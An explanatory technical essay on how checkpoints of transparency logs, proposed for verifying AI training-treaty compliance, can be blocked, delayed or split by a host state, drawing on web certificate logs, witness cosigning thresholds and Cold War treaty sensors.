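# Getting log checkpoints out of a country whose government controls the network

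## What a checkpoint is and how a state can keep it from getting out

A transparency log is a list of records that its operator can extend but cannot alter without being detected. The best-known logs record the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. From time to time the operator signs a checkpoint, a short statement that gives the list's length and a fingerprint of its contents. The operator sends the checkpoint to outside parties called witnesses. Each witness confirms that the list has only grown since the last checkpoint it saw, then adds its own signature, called a cosignature.

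An AI treaty could use the same mechanism. If two governments agreed to limit large training runs, each data centre under the agreement might log which chips ran and when, and send checkpoints of the log to witnesses abroad. The records could stay on site for inspectors to read later under agreed rules. The verifier is the foreign government or international body that relies on the log, and the host state is the government on whose territory the data centre stands. But a checkpoint normally leaves the country over a network that the host state controls, so the host can block it, delay it, or let it reach only some witnesses.

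As of December 2026, no AI treaty in force requires such logs. The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the Council of Europe (2026) describes as the first legally binding treaty of its kind, had 21 signatories in June 2026, but it deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law and sets up no logs for foreign witnesses. The accord that President Trump and the heads of AI companies signed on 29 September 2026 includes independent audits, but it is a voluntary pact with companies, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) reviews ways to verify a slowdown, but only in a scenario that starts after some future warning shot. Evidence on how treaty checkpoints would fare therefore has to come from related systems.

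### Hashes, signatures and a tree of four entries

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, 32 bytes in the logs discussed here. The same input always gives the same output, changing one letter gives an unrelated output, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same output. Anyone with the 32 bytes can later check whether a file matches them. The hash reveals almost nothing about the file unless its contents are easy to guess.

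A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The holder of the private key computes a signature on a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message. If someone changes even one character of the message, the check fails. A state that carries a signed message over its network can therefore drop or delay it, but cannot edit it without the recipient noticing.

A Merkle tree condenses many hashes into one. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, define the tree for web certificate logs, and it works the same way for any records. Take four entries, E1 to E4, perhaps four readings from a rack of chips. With H for the hash function and ‖ for joining strings end to end, the tree is:

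```
A = H(0 ‖ E1)     B = H(0 ‖ E2)     C = H(0 ‖ E3)     D = H(0 ‖ E4)

P = H(1 ‖ A ‖ B)                    Q = H(1 ‖ C ‖ D)

Root = H(1 ‖ P ‖ Q)
```

The leading byte, 0 or 1, distinguishes entries from inner nodes, so nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as a record. If the operator publishes the root and later alters E2, B changes, which changes P and then the root, so the new root no longer matches the published one. Publishing the 32-byte root therefore commits the operator to all four entries and their order.

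The tree also lets the operator prove that a record is in the log by sending only a few hashes with it. To prove this for E4, the operator sends E4 with C and P. The recipient computes D, then Q, then the root, and compares the result with the root in the checkpoint. The proof takes two hashes for a log of four entries and at most 25 for a log of twenty million.

The consistency proof, which shows that a longer log extends a shorter one, matters more for the export problem. Suppose the operator published the root H(1 ‖ P ‖ C) when the log held only three entries. The operator then adds E4, publishes the new root, and sends P, C and D as the proof. The recipient hashes P with C to get the old root, then hashes C with D to get Q, and P with Q to get the new root. The same P and C went into both roots, so the first three entries are the same in both versions of the log. If the operator had replaced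 E2 in the meantime, P would have changed, and no choice of hashes would produce both roots.

### How small a checkpoint is

C2SP, a community project that publishes open cryptographic specifications, defines a common checkpoint format in *Transparency Log Checkpoints*. The body has three lines: the log's name, the number of entries, and the root hash encoded as text. A blank line follows, then one or more signatures. The specification's example is a checkpoint for a made-up log named "behind-the-sofa" with 20,852,163 entries.

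The checkpoint takes 208 bytes, counting line breaks: 28 for the name, 9 for the number of entries, 45 for the hash, 1 for the blank line and 125 for the signature line. Much of that is text encoding and the name, which appears twice. If the sender and recipient had agreed on the name beforehand, the sender could strip the message to an 8-byte number of entries, a 32-byte hash and a 64-byte signature, 104 bytes in all.

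The witness also needs a consistency proof. Laurie and colleagues give its maximum length in hashes as the base-2 logarithm of the number of entries, rounded up, plus one. For 20,852,163 entries, the limit is 26 hashes, or 832 bytes. Doubling the number of entries raises the limit by one hash.

These figures assume Ed25519, a widely used signature scheme with 64-byte signatures, which an older version of the *tlog checkpoint* specification recommended. As of April 2026, the specification allows other schemes but recommends ML-DSA-44, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. *Transparency Log Cosignatures* makes the same recommendation for new witnesses. An ML-DSA-44 signature is 2,420 bytes under NIST's *Module-Lattice-Based Digital Signature Standard*, nearly 38 times as long as an Ed25519 signature.

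| | With Ed25519 | With ML-DSA-44 |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint as text, one signature | 208 bytes | about 3,360 bytes |
| Number of entries, hash and signature only | 104 bytes | 2,460 bytes |
| The same plus the longest consistency proof | 936 bytes | 3,292 bytes |
| One year of hourly checkpoints, as text | 1.8 megabytes | 29 megabytes |

The ML-DSA-44 format also has room for an 8-byte timestamp, which the text figure includes and the stripped figure leaves out. These size differences don't matter on an ordinary internet line, but they do on a very narrow channel. A clerk could read the 104-byte version over the telephone as 208 hexadecimal digits, which is tedious but feasible, while the 2,460-byte version would take 4,920 digits. A treaty meant to last for decades still has good reason to accept the larger signature, because anyone who could derive the private key from the public one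 could sign checkpoints at will.

### What a witness checks, and what a split view is

For each log, a witness only has to store the latest checkpoint it cosigned. Under the *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, the log's operator submits a new checkpoint, the number of entries at the previous one, and a consistency proof between the two. The witness checks the operator's signature, checks that the old size matches its records, and verifies the proof. It then saves the new checkpoint before replying with a timestamped cosignature. If the old size is wrong, the witness rejects the submission and returns the size it has on record. If the proof fails, it also rejects the submission, and may keep it as possible evidence of cheating.

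The witness does not look at the entries. *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, from transparency.dev, points out that a witness to a log of firmware could not tell whether the firmware was legitimate. In the treaty case, the witness would not even have the entries. *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026) describes a design close to what a treaty would need, in which the log stays private and only checkpoints leave the premises. It is one person's draft, submitted to the internet's standards body in August 2026, and it acknowledges that a log of false records can be flawlessly witnessed. Witnessing also cannot prove that every record went into the log, or that the operator keeps no second log elsewhere.

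In a November 2022 discussion on the mailing list of Sigsum, a transparency-log project, one participant observed that a cosignature shows only that nobody has presented a split view to the cosigning witness, not that no split view exists.

A split view is a pair of versions of one log, neither of which extends the other. For example, an operator might show witness 1 the entries E1, E2, E3 and E4, and witness 2 the entries E1, E2, X3 and X4. Both trees are well formed, and the operator has signed both roots. Each later checkpoint extends what its recipient saw before, so both witnesses keep cosigning in good faith. They discover the fraud when they compare checkpoints and find two different roots for a log of four entries. Anyone can check this proof, since only the holder of the key could have signed both roots.

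So the defence depends on observers comparing their views of the log. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that an operator can get around their auditing by showing inconsistent views, but their document does not specify a remedy. A partition attack cuts, filters or delays traffic so that separated observers cannot compare views. As a safeguard, *Transparency Log Cosignatures* lets users of a log wait to rely on a checkpoint until a quorum, an agreed number of witnesses, has cosigned it.

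### Blocking, delaying and selecting

Blocking is the crudest of the three methods. Suppose the data centre's equipment signs a checkpoint at 13:00 and tries to connect to a witness abroad. A router controlled by the host state discards the packets, and does so again when the equipment retries. The latest checkpoint the witness has is the one from 12:00. Encryption does not help, because the router can block packets based on their destination alone. A state can also block all packets, whatever their destination, by taking the whole country offline.

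The witness can notice a missing checkpoint only if it knows when to expect one, so Mih's draft requires the operator to declare a maximum interval between checkpoints. A treaty log should probably issue one every hour even if it has no new entries, because otherwise the witness cannot tell an idle weekend from a cut cable. Even then, it cannot know from abroad whether a digger cut a fibre, the power failed or a ministry ordered the checkpoints stopped, so the host can always blame one of the first two.

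The state can also let a checkpoint out but block the cosignature on its way back. The witness is then up to date, but people at the site, including any resident inspector who relies on cosigned checkpoints, have no proof that it is.

Delay is harder to spot. Suppose the state holds every checkpoint for six hours and then forwards it unchanged. The signatures and consistency proofs are still valid. After the initial six-hour gap, checkpoints arrive every hour, so the log looks healthy to the witness even though it is always six hours out of date. The state can even hide the initial gap by lengthening the intervals gradually. For example, adding five minutes to each of 72 intervals produces a six-hour delay.

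The three lines of a standard checkpoint contain no date that would expose this. An ML-DSA-44 signature can carry a time, though the field may be zero, and Mih's format has a field for the time of issue. Either time can be trusted only as far as the person or device that holds the key. The only time the host cannot falsify is the one on the witness's own cosignature, but it records only when the checkpoint arrived, and the host can make that later by holding the checkpoint back.

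Engineers have met this problem even without a hostile state. Sigsum's *checkpoint timestamp continued* (2021) is a design note on an attack in which neither the log nor the witnesses break a rule, so nobody can prove misconduct afterwards. The attack works when a monitor, meaning someone who reads the log for suspicious entries, misses part of the checkpoint history. The note's first remedy is to put a time on each checkpoint, which witnesses verify roughly and monitors check for freshness. A commenter added that freshness has to depend on the log. One log may issue a checkpoint every six hours regardless, while a year-old checkpoint may be acceptable for a slow log. The current specification, the *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, ends with an unfinished item on how to stop anyone from cutting monitors off from other users with a split tree or a stale view.

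Selective delivery means choosing which checkpoints get out, or who gets them. A state could let every checkpoint pass until an hour before a forbidden training run, then block them and claim network maintenance. Choosing among recipients has limited value to the state, at least if the log is honest. A checkpoint carries its own proof of origin, so a recipient can verify it whatever route it takes. If the state sends current checkpoints to a witness in Geneva but withholds them from one in Singapore, the Geneva witness can forward its copy over lines the state does not control.

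For the same reason, a split view between two foreign witnesses would last only until they compared roots. It would last longer between a witness abroad and someone inside the country, such as a resident inspector whose every call goes through the host's exchanges. Mih's general condition is that an operator who wants to keep up two histories must control or cut off every witness the verifier consults.

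### Control of the wires, the log and the key

How much the host gains by cutting the connection depends on what else it controls. It can gain only within the unprotected interval, which is the time since the last checkpoint that reached the outside.

A host is in the weakest position when it controls only the wires, and the log and its signing key sit in equipment it cannot open, perhaps under joint seal. While the connection is cut, the host can hide every new entry from the outside world but cannot change any of them. When the connection returns, the equipment sends its newest checkpoint, and inspectors can read the entries made during the outage as the equipment recorded them. The entries stay hidden permanently only if the host destroys the equipment or never reconnects it, and destruction is hard to pass off as a routine fault.

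A host that also runs the log decides what goes into it. It can leave out a record or append a false one, whether or not the network connection is up. It can also delete the stored record behind an old entry, but the hash stays in the tree, so an inspector who asks for the record will find it missing. Whether the host can rewrite entries depends on the device that holds the signing key. *Transparency Log Checkpoints* forbids a log from signing a checkpoint that is inconsistent with one it signed before, but something has to enforce that rule. A sealed signing device can enforce it by storing the last root it signed and requiring a consistency proof before it signs the next. The host can then alter only entries that the device has not yet covered, which is at most an hour's worth if the device signs hourly. A sealed device that doesn't store the last root will sign any history the host submits,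 so it prevents rewriting no better than if the host held the key itself.

An implementation mistake can undo the protection. The witness protocol warns that if a witness checks the old size and saves the new checkpoint in separate steps, two simultaneous requests can race, and the slower one can overwrite a newer checkpoint with an older one. A carelessly designed signing device would have the same flaw, and a host that runs the log would be well placed to trigger it.

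A host that also holds the signing key can rewrite the log from the last exported checkpoint onward. It can replace the real entries with ones it prefers and sign any number of checkpoints over them, with any timestamps. It can also run a split view. It still cannot change anything before the last exported checkpoint, because the witness has that root on file. Mih likewise notes that a thief who steals a signing key can forge future checkpoints, but that any that contradict the witnessed history will fail the witness's check.

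| What the host controls | Hidden while the cut lasts | Still hidden after reconnection | Open to rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wires | All entries since the last exported checkpoint | Nothing, if the equipment survives | Nothing |
| Wires and log, with a sealed signing device that remembers | The same | Records the host left out or falsified when it made the entry | Entries since the last signature |
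| Wires, log and key | The same | Anything that happened since the last exported checkpoint | All entries since the last exported checkpoint |

### A 72-hour cut

Suppose a data centre adds 150 entries to its log every hour and then signs a checkpoint. On Monday at 12:00 it exports a checkpoint that covers 20,852,163 entries, and a witness abroad cosigns it. At 12:05 the host state cuts the line, and none of the next 72 checkpoints gets out while the line is down. On Thursday at 12:05 the line comes back, and the data centre sends its newest checkpoint, signed at 12:00, which covers 20,862,963 entries. It also sends a consistency proof of at most 26 hashes.

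The old size matches the witness's records and the proof is valid, so under the protocol the witness cosigns. It would do the same for each of the three hosts, because any log that extends Monday's checkpoint passes the test, no matter who wrote the new entries.

How far the 10,800 new entries can be trusted depends on what the host controlled. If it controlled only the wires, they are a true record that arrived late. If it also ran the log but a sealed device signed the checkpoints, the host can hand over the 72 missing ones. As long as the host cannot reset the device's clock, these checkpoints show that the entries were fixed hour by hour, though some entries may have been false or incomplete from the start. If the host held the signing key, it may have written all 10,800 entries on Thursday morning. The 72 missing checkpoints cannot rule this out, because a computer can sign that many,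 each with a plausible time, in well under a second.

Another participant in the Sigsum discussion explained that two cosignatures together prove that every entry in the smaller tree is still in the larger one. For this log, that proof covers the 20,852,163 entries up to Monday noon. If the host had tried to remove an entry from Monday morning, the proof would have failed and the witness would have had a signed submission as evidence. The witness can state only that the later entries existed by 12:05 on Thursday. If one of them is labelled "Tuesday, 03:00", the witness cannot confirm or refute that time. Past the last witnessed checkpoint, a log is as weak as one with no witness, and Mih's draft forbids operators to claim otherwise.

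A checkpoint protects only the entries logged before it. The exposed entries here make up about 0.05 percent of the log, but they could still cover an entire forbidden run if it fits into three days. More frequent checkpoints would hardly have helped. If the data centre had exported one every minute, the last to get out would have been from 12:04 or 12:05 instead of 12:00, and a host with the key would still have had three days to rewrite the later entries. Preventing that would have required a second route out of the country or a signing key the host couldn't reach.

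## Web certificate logs and the state-controlled internet provider

Engineers who secure the web have worked on the reverse of this problem since 2011. In their version, the person who needs protection is inside the hostile network, and the evidence that would expose a fraud is outside it.

### The DigiNotar break-in

When a browser connects to a mail service, the service presents a certificate, a signed statement that a given public key belongs to the service's domain. Companies called certificate authorities sign these statements. Browsers trust hundreds of authorities, directly or indirectly, and any of them can technically sign a certificate for any domain, so an attacker only has to break into the weakest one.

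In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the security company Fox-IT's final report for the Dutch government, dates the intruder's access to the web servers to 17 June and to the signing servers to 1 July. On 10 July the intruder issued a certificate that covered the addresses under google.com. DigiNotar's staff noticed on 19 July that some certificates did not match the office records, and revoked the forgeries they could find, but missed the Google certificate. Fox-IT's interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011), notes that the signing system's records did not contain that certificate's serial number.

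The intruder had administrator rights on all eight signing servers. DigiNotar kept its log files on those servers, and Fox-IT found signs of tampering, so a log without suspicious entries couldn't rule out misuse. If DigiNotar had kept a transparency log and regularly sent checkpoints to someone outside the company, the deletions would have been detectable.

From 4 August an attacker used the certificate on a large scale to impersonate Google to people in Iran. Many browsers check with the issuing authority whether a certificate is still valid, and these queries went to DigiNotar's server in the Netherlands. The server replied "good" 654,313 times, to 298,140 internet addresses. It gave that reply because the standard at the time required it for any serial number the authority hadn't revoked, even one it had no record of. About 95 percent of the queries came from Iran. The number of addresses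 is a rough guide to the number of victims, since several people can share one address.

Google's Chrome browser detected the fraud because it had a built-in list of the authorities allowed to issue certificates for Google's own sites, and DigiNotar was not on it. On 28 August, 49 days after the intruder issued the certificate, a customer of the Iranian provider ParsOnline posted Chrome's warning on a Google support forum. DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next evening and was bankrupt within a month.

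Chrome ran its check locally, so the interceptor had no way to influence it. But the warning appeared in Iran, and it stopped the attack only because the user could tell someone abroad. He could still reach the forum. He also had a working VPN, an encrypted tunnel to a computer elsewhere, and according to eWeek the warning did not appear when he opened Gmail through it. The status queries to the Netherlands were a third open route, and without them Fox-IT could not have counted the victims. An attacker who controlled all traffic out of the country could have blocked all three routes. A reader commenting from Iran on Google's *An update on attempted man-in-the-middle attacks* (2011) wrote that the authorities had started filtering that page five hours earlier. Nobody confirmed this, but such a filter takes little effort.

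It is not certain that an internet provider or the Iranian state carried out the interception. Mikko (2011), in *DigiNotar Hacked by Black.Spook and Iranian Hackers*, wrote at the time that a government or a rogue provider could reroute traffic this way, and Fox-IT found several traces of an intruder located in Iran. But Hoogstraaten and colleagues thought it unlikely that equipment at a provider had intercepted the traffic directly. About 6,000 of the affected addresses were outside Iran, mostly proxies, VPN servers and exits of the Tor anonymity network, whose encrypted connections such equipment could not have read. The queries also came in bursts. Both facts fit an attacker who planted false entries in the servers that translate domain names into network addresses. Such entries expire after a while, which would explain the bursts, and many VPN users still look up names through a local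 server, which would explain the addresses outside Iran.

### Certificate Transparency and gossip

Chrome's list protected only Google's sites, and browser makers cannot build in a list for the whole web. Certificate Transparency, the system of public certificate logs, is the more general solution. Transparency.dev lists Al Cutter, Emilia Käsper, Adam Langley and Ben Laurie as the system's pioneers.

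A certificate authority submits each new certificate to public logs, and each log's operator returns a signed, timestamped promise to include it. The website presents these promises along with its certificate, and the browser rejects a certificate that lacks them. Domain owners search the logs for certificates they did not request. Under these rules, the forged Google certificate would have had to appear in public logs before Chrome accepted it, and Google could probably have found it within days of 10 July.

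Browsers normally check only the promises, not whether the certificate is in the log that everyone else sees. Syta, Tamas and colleagues pointed out in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015) that an attacker who obtained the keys of one authority and two logs, by theft or coercion, could defeat the system. The attacker can sign a false certificate and two false promises, and show them only to the victim. Newer kinds of transparency log close part of this gap. Their users check a proof that the entry is in the tree, as the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda explained in a December 2025 post on Transparency.dev. The attacker then has to build a false tree as well, which makes the fraud a split view.

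The original remedy for split views is gossip, in which observers keep the checkpoints they have seen and later compare them with one another. One advantage is that anyone can join, so nobody has to decide in advance whom to trust.

Syta and colleagues raised two objections to comparing checkpoints. The first is that the comparison usually happens after the user has accepted the data, because browser makers do not want to delay every page, and an attacker can install software that switches the comparison off before it runs. The second is more serious for a treaty. An attacker who controls the victim's access network, such as a provider under an authoritarian state, can block the comparison for as long as the victim stays on that network, and the only symptom is failed connections, which happen on any bad line. A person with a laptop may eventually travel abroad and compare checkpoints there,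 but a data centre stays in the country, so the comparison depends on someone carrying its checkpoints out.

*Think Global, Act Local* (Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues, 2020) cited an earlier finding that gossip had "next to no deployment in the wild". It attributed this to the existing proposals needing changes to internet infrastructure, communication among many participants, or a blockchain.

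### Cosigning before acceptance

CoSi, a protocol by Syta and colleagues, moves the comparison to before publication. The authority sends each statement to a group of witnesses, then publishes it with their cosignatures. A user accepts the statement only if enough witnesses have signed. The user already has the witnesses' public keys, so the check works offline and a hostile provider can't block it. An attacker who has stolen the authority's key must either steal many witnesses' keys too or submit the forgery to honest witnesses, who will then have a record of it.

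With a handful of witnesses, the authority can simply attach their signatures one after another. CoSi is for groups of thousands, and it merges all the signatures into one. It uses Schnorr signatures, which depend on a public number G for which nobody knows a practical way to get from G^x back to x. For a statement S and a hash function H, the steps are:

```
Keys          witness i keeps x_i secret and publishes X_i = G^(x_i)
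Commitment    witness i picks a random v_i and sends V_i = G^(v_i)
Challenge     the authority multiplies all V_i into V and sends c = H(V ‖ S)
Response      witness i sends r_i = v_i − c·x_i
Signature     (c, r), where r is the sum of all r_i
```

To check the signature, the user multiplies the public keys X_i into a single key X and computes G^r · X^c. The terms with c·x_i cancel, leaving V. The user then checks that H(V ‖ S) equals c, which fails if any listed witness did not take part. The witnesses form a tree, and each one adds its share to those from the branches below before passing the result up, so the authority never has to handle thousands of messages.

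If some witnesses don't respond, the authority can go ahead without them and record who was missing. The user then leaves out the missing witnesses' keys and decides whether enough remain. A merged signature takes under 100 bytes when nearly all witnesses sign. With 8,192 witnesses and the worst pattern of absences, it takes about 1,090 bytes, compared with 524,288 bytes for 8,192 separate Ed25519 signatures.

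Syta and colleagues tested CoSi on up to 32 physical machines that simulated as many as 33,825 witnesses, with a 200-millisecond round-trip delay between any two. With 8,192 witnesses, a signing round took slightly over two seconds on average and never as long as three, which is negligible for a log that issues a checkpoint every hour. Collecting separate signatures became impractical beyond about 256 witnesses. The team also added CoSi to Google's certificate log software, which took 315 lines of changes and less than a week of one person's work.

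Syta and colleagues assume that the authority and the witnesses can generally reach each other, though not that the user can reach anyone honest. That assumption would have held in Iran in 2011, where only the victims were behind the interceptor and the authority was in the Netherlands. At a treaty data centre, the signer is behind the host's routers and the reader is abroad, so the traffic that CoSi shifts to the moment of signing has to cross lines the host controls. Cosignatures still let a resident inspector check offline that foreign witnesses have seen the same checkpoint. They also protect the verifier abroad against a split view, but they don't help get the checkpoint out.

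### Separate signatures and a count

A treaty log would hardly need thousands of witnesses. Meiklejohn and colleagues designed a simpler protocol for small groups, in which witnesses never communicate with each other. In the first phase, the log's operator sends a checkpoint to every witness, and those that are online check it in the usual way. In the second phase, a client asks the witnesses for their recent checkpoints, which they sign individually, and accepts any checkpoint that enough of them have signed. Each client can set its own rule, such as requiring a particular witness's signature.

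This division suits the treaty case rather well because only the first phase crosses the host's border if the witnesses and the verifier are all abroad. In simulations with a 100-millisecond delay on every message, the first phase took 0.48 seconds in a setting modelled on certificate logs and 3.1 seconds in a harsher one where the operator often had to retry. The second phase took about 0.2 seconds. Nine separate signatures add 576 bytes with Ed25519, or 21,780 bytes with ML-DSA-44.

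### How many cosignatures are enough

Suppose a log has n witnesses, of which m are honest, and a checkpoint is valid once it has k cosignatures. An honest witness never signs two conflicting checkpoints, but a dishonest one may sign both or refuse to sign anything.

For a split view, the attacker needs k cosignatures on each of two conflicting checkpoints, 2k in all. Only n witnesses exist, so at least 2k − n of them must have signed both. If that number is larger than n − m, the number of dishonest witnesses, then at least one honest witness must have signed both, which is impossible. The split view therefore fails if

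```
2k − n > n − m,   which is the same as   k > n − m/2
```

No smaller threshold is safe. Möller derived the rule in a post to the Sigsum mailing list and described the best attack. The attacker shows one version to half of the honest witnesses and the other to the rest, and all the dishonest witnesses sign both. Meiklejohn and colleagues proved the same threshold in different notation.

With nine witnesses, eight of them honest, the threshold must be greater than 9 − 4 = 5, so at least 6. If the threshold is 5, the attacker shows each version to a different four of the honest witnesses, adds the dishonest witness's signature to both, and gets five signatures on each. If the threshold is 6, the attacker needs twelve signatures but can get only ten, one from each honest witness and two from the dishonest one.

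The same threshold limits how many witnesses the log can lose, because every new checkpoint needs six cosignatures. If the host state cuts off three of the eight honest witnesses, five remain, and the log stops unless the dishonest witness signs. A witness that works for the host will presumably do whatever suits the host, so the log can be relied on to keep working only while it can reach at least k honest witnesses.

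A higher threshold gives more protection against dishonest witnesses and less against missing ones. For nine witnesses the figures are:

| Cosignatures required | Dishonest witnesses that still cannot create a split view | Missing cosignatures that stop the log |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | none | 5 |
| 6 | up to 2 | 4 |
| 7 | up to 4 | 3 |
| 8 | up to 6 | 2 |
| 9 | up to 8 | 1 |

Dishonest witnesses can also refuse to sign, so the larger numbers in the middle column are less useful than they look. With a threshold of 7, four dishonest witnesses cannot split the log but can halt it at any time. Nine witnesses can withstand both kinds of attack from at most two dishonest members. The best threshold for this is 6, because the log can then keep running even if one honest witness is also lost.

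Operators do not always choose the safe threshold. In January, Dahlberg (2025) proposed on the Sigsum list that users of one log require 8 cosignatures out of 15. Möller pointed out that an attacker who controlled the log and a single witness could then split the view, getting seven honest witnesses to sign each version and the dishonest one to sign both. He still called the policy a reasonable starting point. The 15 witnesses were identical devices, and he thought the easiest way to attack them was through their software updates, which could compromise all of them as easily as one. A higher threshold wouldn't have helped against that attack.

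The formula assumes that witnesses fail and cheat independently, and a host state can break that assumption too. If traffic to nine foreign witnesses leaves the country through the same few gateways, the host can cut off all nine about as easily as three. Adding witnesses abroad protects against a local power failure or bribe, but not against the host blocking those gateways.

Witnesses inside the country would keep the log running during a cut, but the host could pressure them. If four of the nine witnesses are domestic and the host controls them all, it could show one version of the log to two foreign witnesses and another to the other three, and both versions would reach six cosignatures. Syta and colleagues suggest that users group the witnesses by region and require a minimum from several regions. A treaty could require, for example, that at least four of the five foreign witnesses sign.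 Two versions would then need eight foreign signatures, but five honest witnesses would supply only five because each would sign only one version.

### Witness networks in 2026

Cosigning is now used in practice, but the witness networks are young and depend on few organisations. In his 2024 talk *Modern Transparency Logs*, Valsorda called the witness network the part of a transparency system that nobody can build alone. An early network, OmniWitness, covered logs for Go software packages, Android system images and device firmware, among others. Its volunteers had trouble keeping software and lists of logs up to date. TrustFabric, the Google team behind it, then built the ArmoredWitness, a small dedicated device, and placed 15 with custodians. Transparency.dev acknowledges that the ArmoredWitness network relies on the reputation of only one organisation, TrustFabric.

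In April 2026, Google's page of TrustFabric's newer witnesses listed one for development and one for staging, the last test stage before regular service. The production witness was still in preparation. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* describes another staging witness, which updates its list of logs every 15 minutes but does not alert an engineer if it fails at night. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* lists a testing and a staging witness, both with post-quantum keys.

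Sigsum has gone further and published a policy for production use. Rudberg (2026) explains in *Named policies for Sigsum* that it names two logs and three witnesses, run by Glasklar Teknik, Mullvad VPN and Tillitis. All three companies have the same parent company, a weakness Rudberg points out himself. The policy also has too few witnesses to tolerate the loss of one and still be safe against a dishonest one, which by Möller's calculation requires at least four.

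Web certificates may move in the same direction. In February 2026 Google announced that Chrome was developing Merkle Tree Certificates, a successor to today's certificates designed to cope with the size of quantum-resistant signatures. In *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store*, Clements (2026) described a design that makes logging part of issuing a certificate, and said that Chrome would take applications for test cosigners from July. An earlier experiment by Chrome and Cloudflare involved no outside witnesses, according to slides on Transparency.dev. None of these networks was built to withstand a government that wants to stop its own country's log from sending out checkpoints.

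### When a log falls silent

With a safe threshold, the host can no longer keep two accepted histories of the log, but it can still prevent new checkpoints from collecting enough cosignatures. The resident inspector then sees that the newest valid checkpoint is getting old, and the verifier abroad receives nothing. Unlike the fraud of keeping two histories, which nobody could see, this gap is visible to anyone who is looking.

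On the web, somebody usually wants the log to keep running. A software publisher who can't get enough cosignatures can't release the software, and so has good reason to find out why. Witnesses have to be available only when the release is being cosigned, because users can verify the result offline at any later time. This came up when Josefsson was choosing a Sigsum policy for his software. Syta and colleagues rely on the same incentive. They don't try to protect against an authority that stops its own log, since the authority wants the signatures. A host state that is hiding a training run has the opposite incentive, and loses nothing when the log stops unless the treaty penalizes it for that.

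The witnesses may not raise the alarm either, because under the current protocol they only respond to submissions. A declared maximum interval between checkpoints, like the one in Mih's draft, helps only if someone outside acts when a checkpoint is late. Some logs already keep such a schedule. Valsorda's December 2025 post describes a directory of encryption keys that publishes a checkpoint once a day even if nobody has added an entry, though he chose a long interval to reduce the witnesses' work. With a daily interval, a gap in an hourly treaty log could go undetected for up to a day.

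Syta and colleagues also suggest that an authority that has lost contact with most of its witnesses might stop signing until the connection returns. A treaty log should keep signing, because a sealed device's hourly checkpoints are useful after a cut, as in the 72-hour example.

How much a gap means depends on how often gaps occur by accident. The following estimates are for the log with eight honest witnesses and a threshold of 6, assuming that it attempts a checkpoint every hour and that outages are independent. If each witness is reachable 99 percent of the time, the figure Meiklejohn and colleagues use for certificate logs, a checkpoint fails about once every two years. At 90 percent, the figure in their harsher setting, checkpoints fail about 334 times a year, or nearly once a day. A host could hide many deliberate cuts among those failures, and an official abroad who sees a missing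 checkpoint almost every day will soon stop asking about it.

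## Cold War treaty sensors and the hidden-message problem

A host state can have an honest reason to delay a checkpoint. If a foreign government built the device that signs it, the host cannot be sure that the checkpoint contains only what the treaty allows. The United States and the Soviet Union faced this problem during the Cold War, when they planned to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities.

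Much of the theory comes from Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. According to Sandia Lab News' *Gus Simmons* (2024), he started there as a technician in 1954, later led the group that developed the first electromechanical locks to prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, and then designed authentication protocols for arms treaties.

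### Messages the host can read but not forge

To monitor a ban on nuclear tests, a state wants seismometers near the other side's test sites. *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook on security engineering, describes how engineers planned to protect the instruments by putting them in a steel tube, lowering it into a drill hole and filling the hole with concrete. If anyone tried to dig up the tube, the seismometers would record the shaking.

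The readings still had to leave over the host's lines. The monitor, the state that relied on the sensor, needed messages that the host couldn't forge, because the host could otherwise replace the record of an explosion with that of a quiet day. The host needed to read every message, because the station might send other intelligence home along with the seismic data. Ordinary encryption would have satisfied only the monitor. Simmons called a channel that satisfies both sides "authentication without secrecy".

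*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) gives an example with small numbers. The sensor takes a 48-bit reading, adds 16 zeros to the end and encrypts all 64 bits as one block. The receiver decrypts the block and accepts it only if the result ends in 16 zeros. A forger without the encryption key can only guess. Since 2^48 of the 2^64 possible blocks are valid, each guess has a 1 in 65,536 chance of succeeding.

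If the same key encrypts and decrypts, the monitor can't give it to the host in advance, because the host could then forge messages. The monitor can hand it over only after the message has gone out, which is too late to stop any hidden content. Public-key cryptography solved this problem by letting the sensor encrypt with a key sealed inside it, while the host holds a different key that only decrypts. The host can then read each message before forwarding it but can't forge one, and the same is true of a signed checkpoint.

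The planners also expected the parties to lie about the equipment. A state could disown an embarrassing message by claiming that the official in charge of the key had defected and forged it, so both sides had to seal the device before it generated its own key. Each side would suspect the other's hardware of hidden functions, so one proposal was for the builder to supply several devices and let the other side dismantle a sample.

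In *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988), Simmons went further by chaining two or more authentication channels together, so that each party has to trust only the part it supplied and nobody can forge a message undetected unless all parties collude. In *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, Sandia later recommended public-key authentication for the seismic network that monitors the test ban today.

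### Counting missiles in 1,000 silos

The best-known example of a sensor that might report too much is a plan for counting missiles. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) dates the plan to 1978, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating the SALT II arms agreement. The Soviet Union was to verify how many Minuteman missiles the United States had in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them.

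*Nuclear Command and Control* describes a version in which giant trucks would move 100 missiles at random among 1,000 silos, and observers couldn't tell whether a truck was loaded. The Soviets would have had to destroy every silo to be sure of hitting the missiles. A Soviet sensor in each silo would sign a single bit, full or empty, and an American facility would forward it to Moscow. If more than 100 sensors reported a missile, that would mean the United States was cheating.

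Simmons realized that the signature could carry more than the one permitted bit. If it also carried the silo's location, the Soviets could target the silo.

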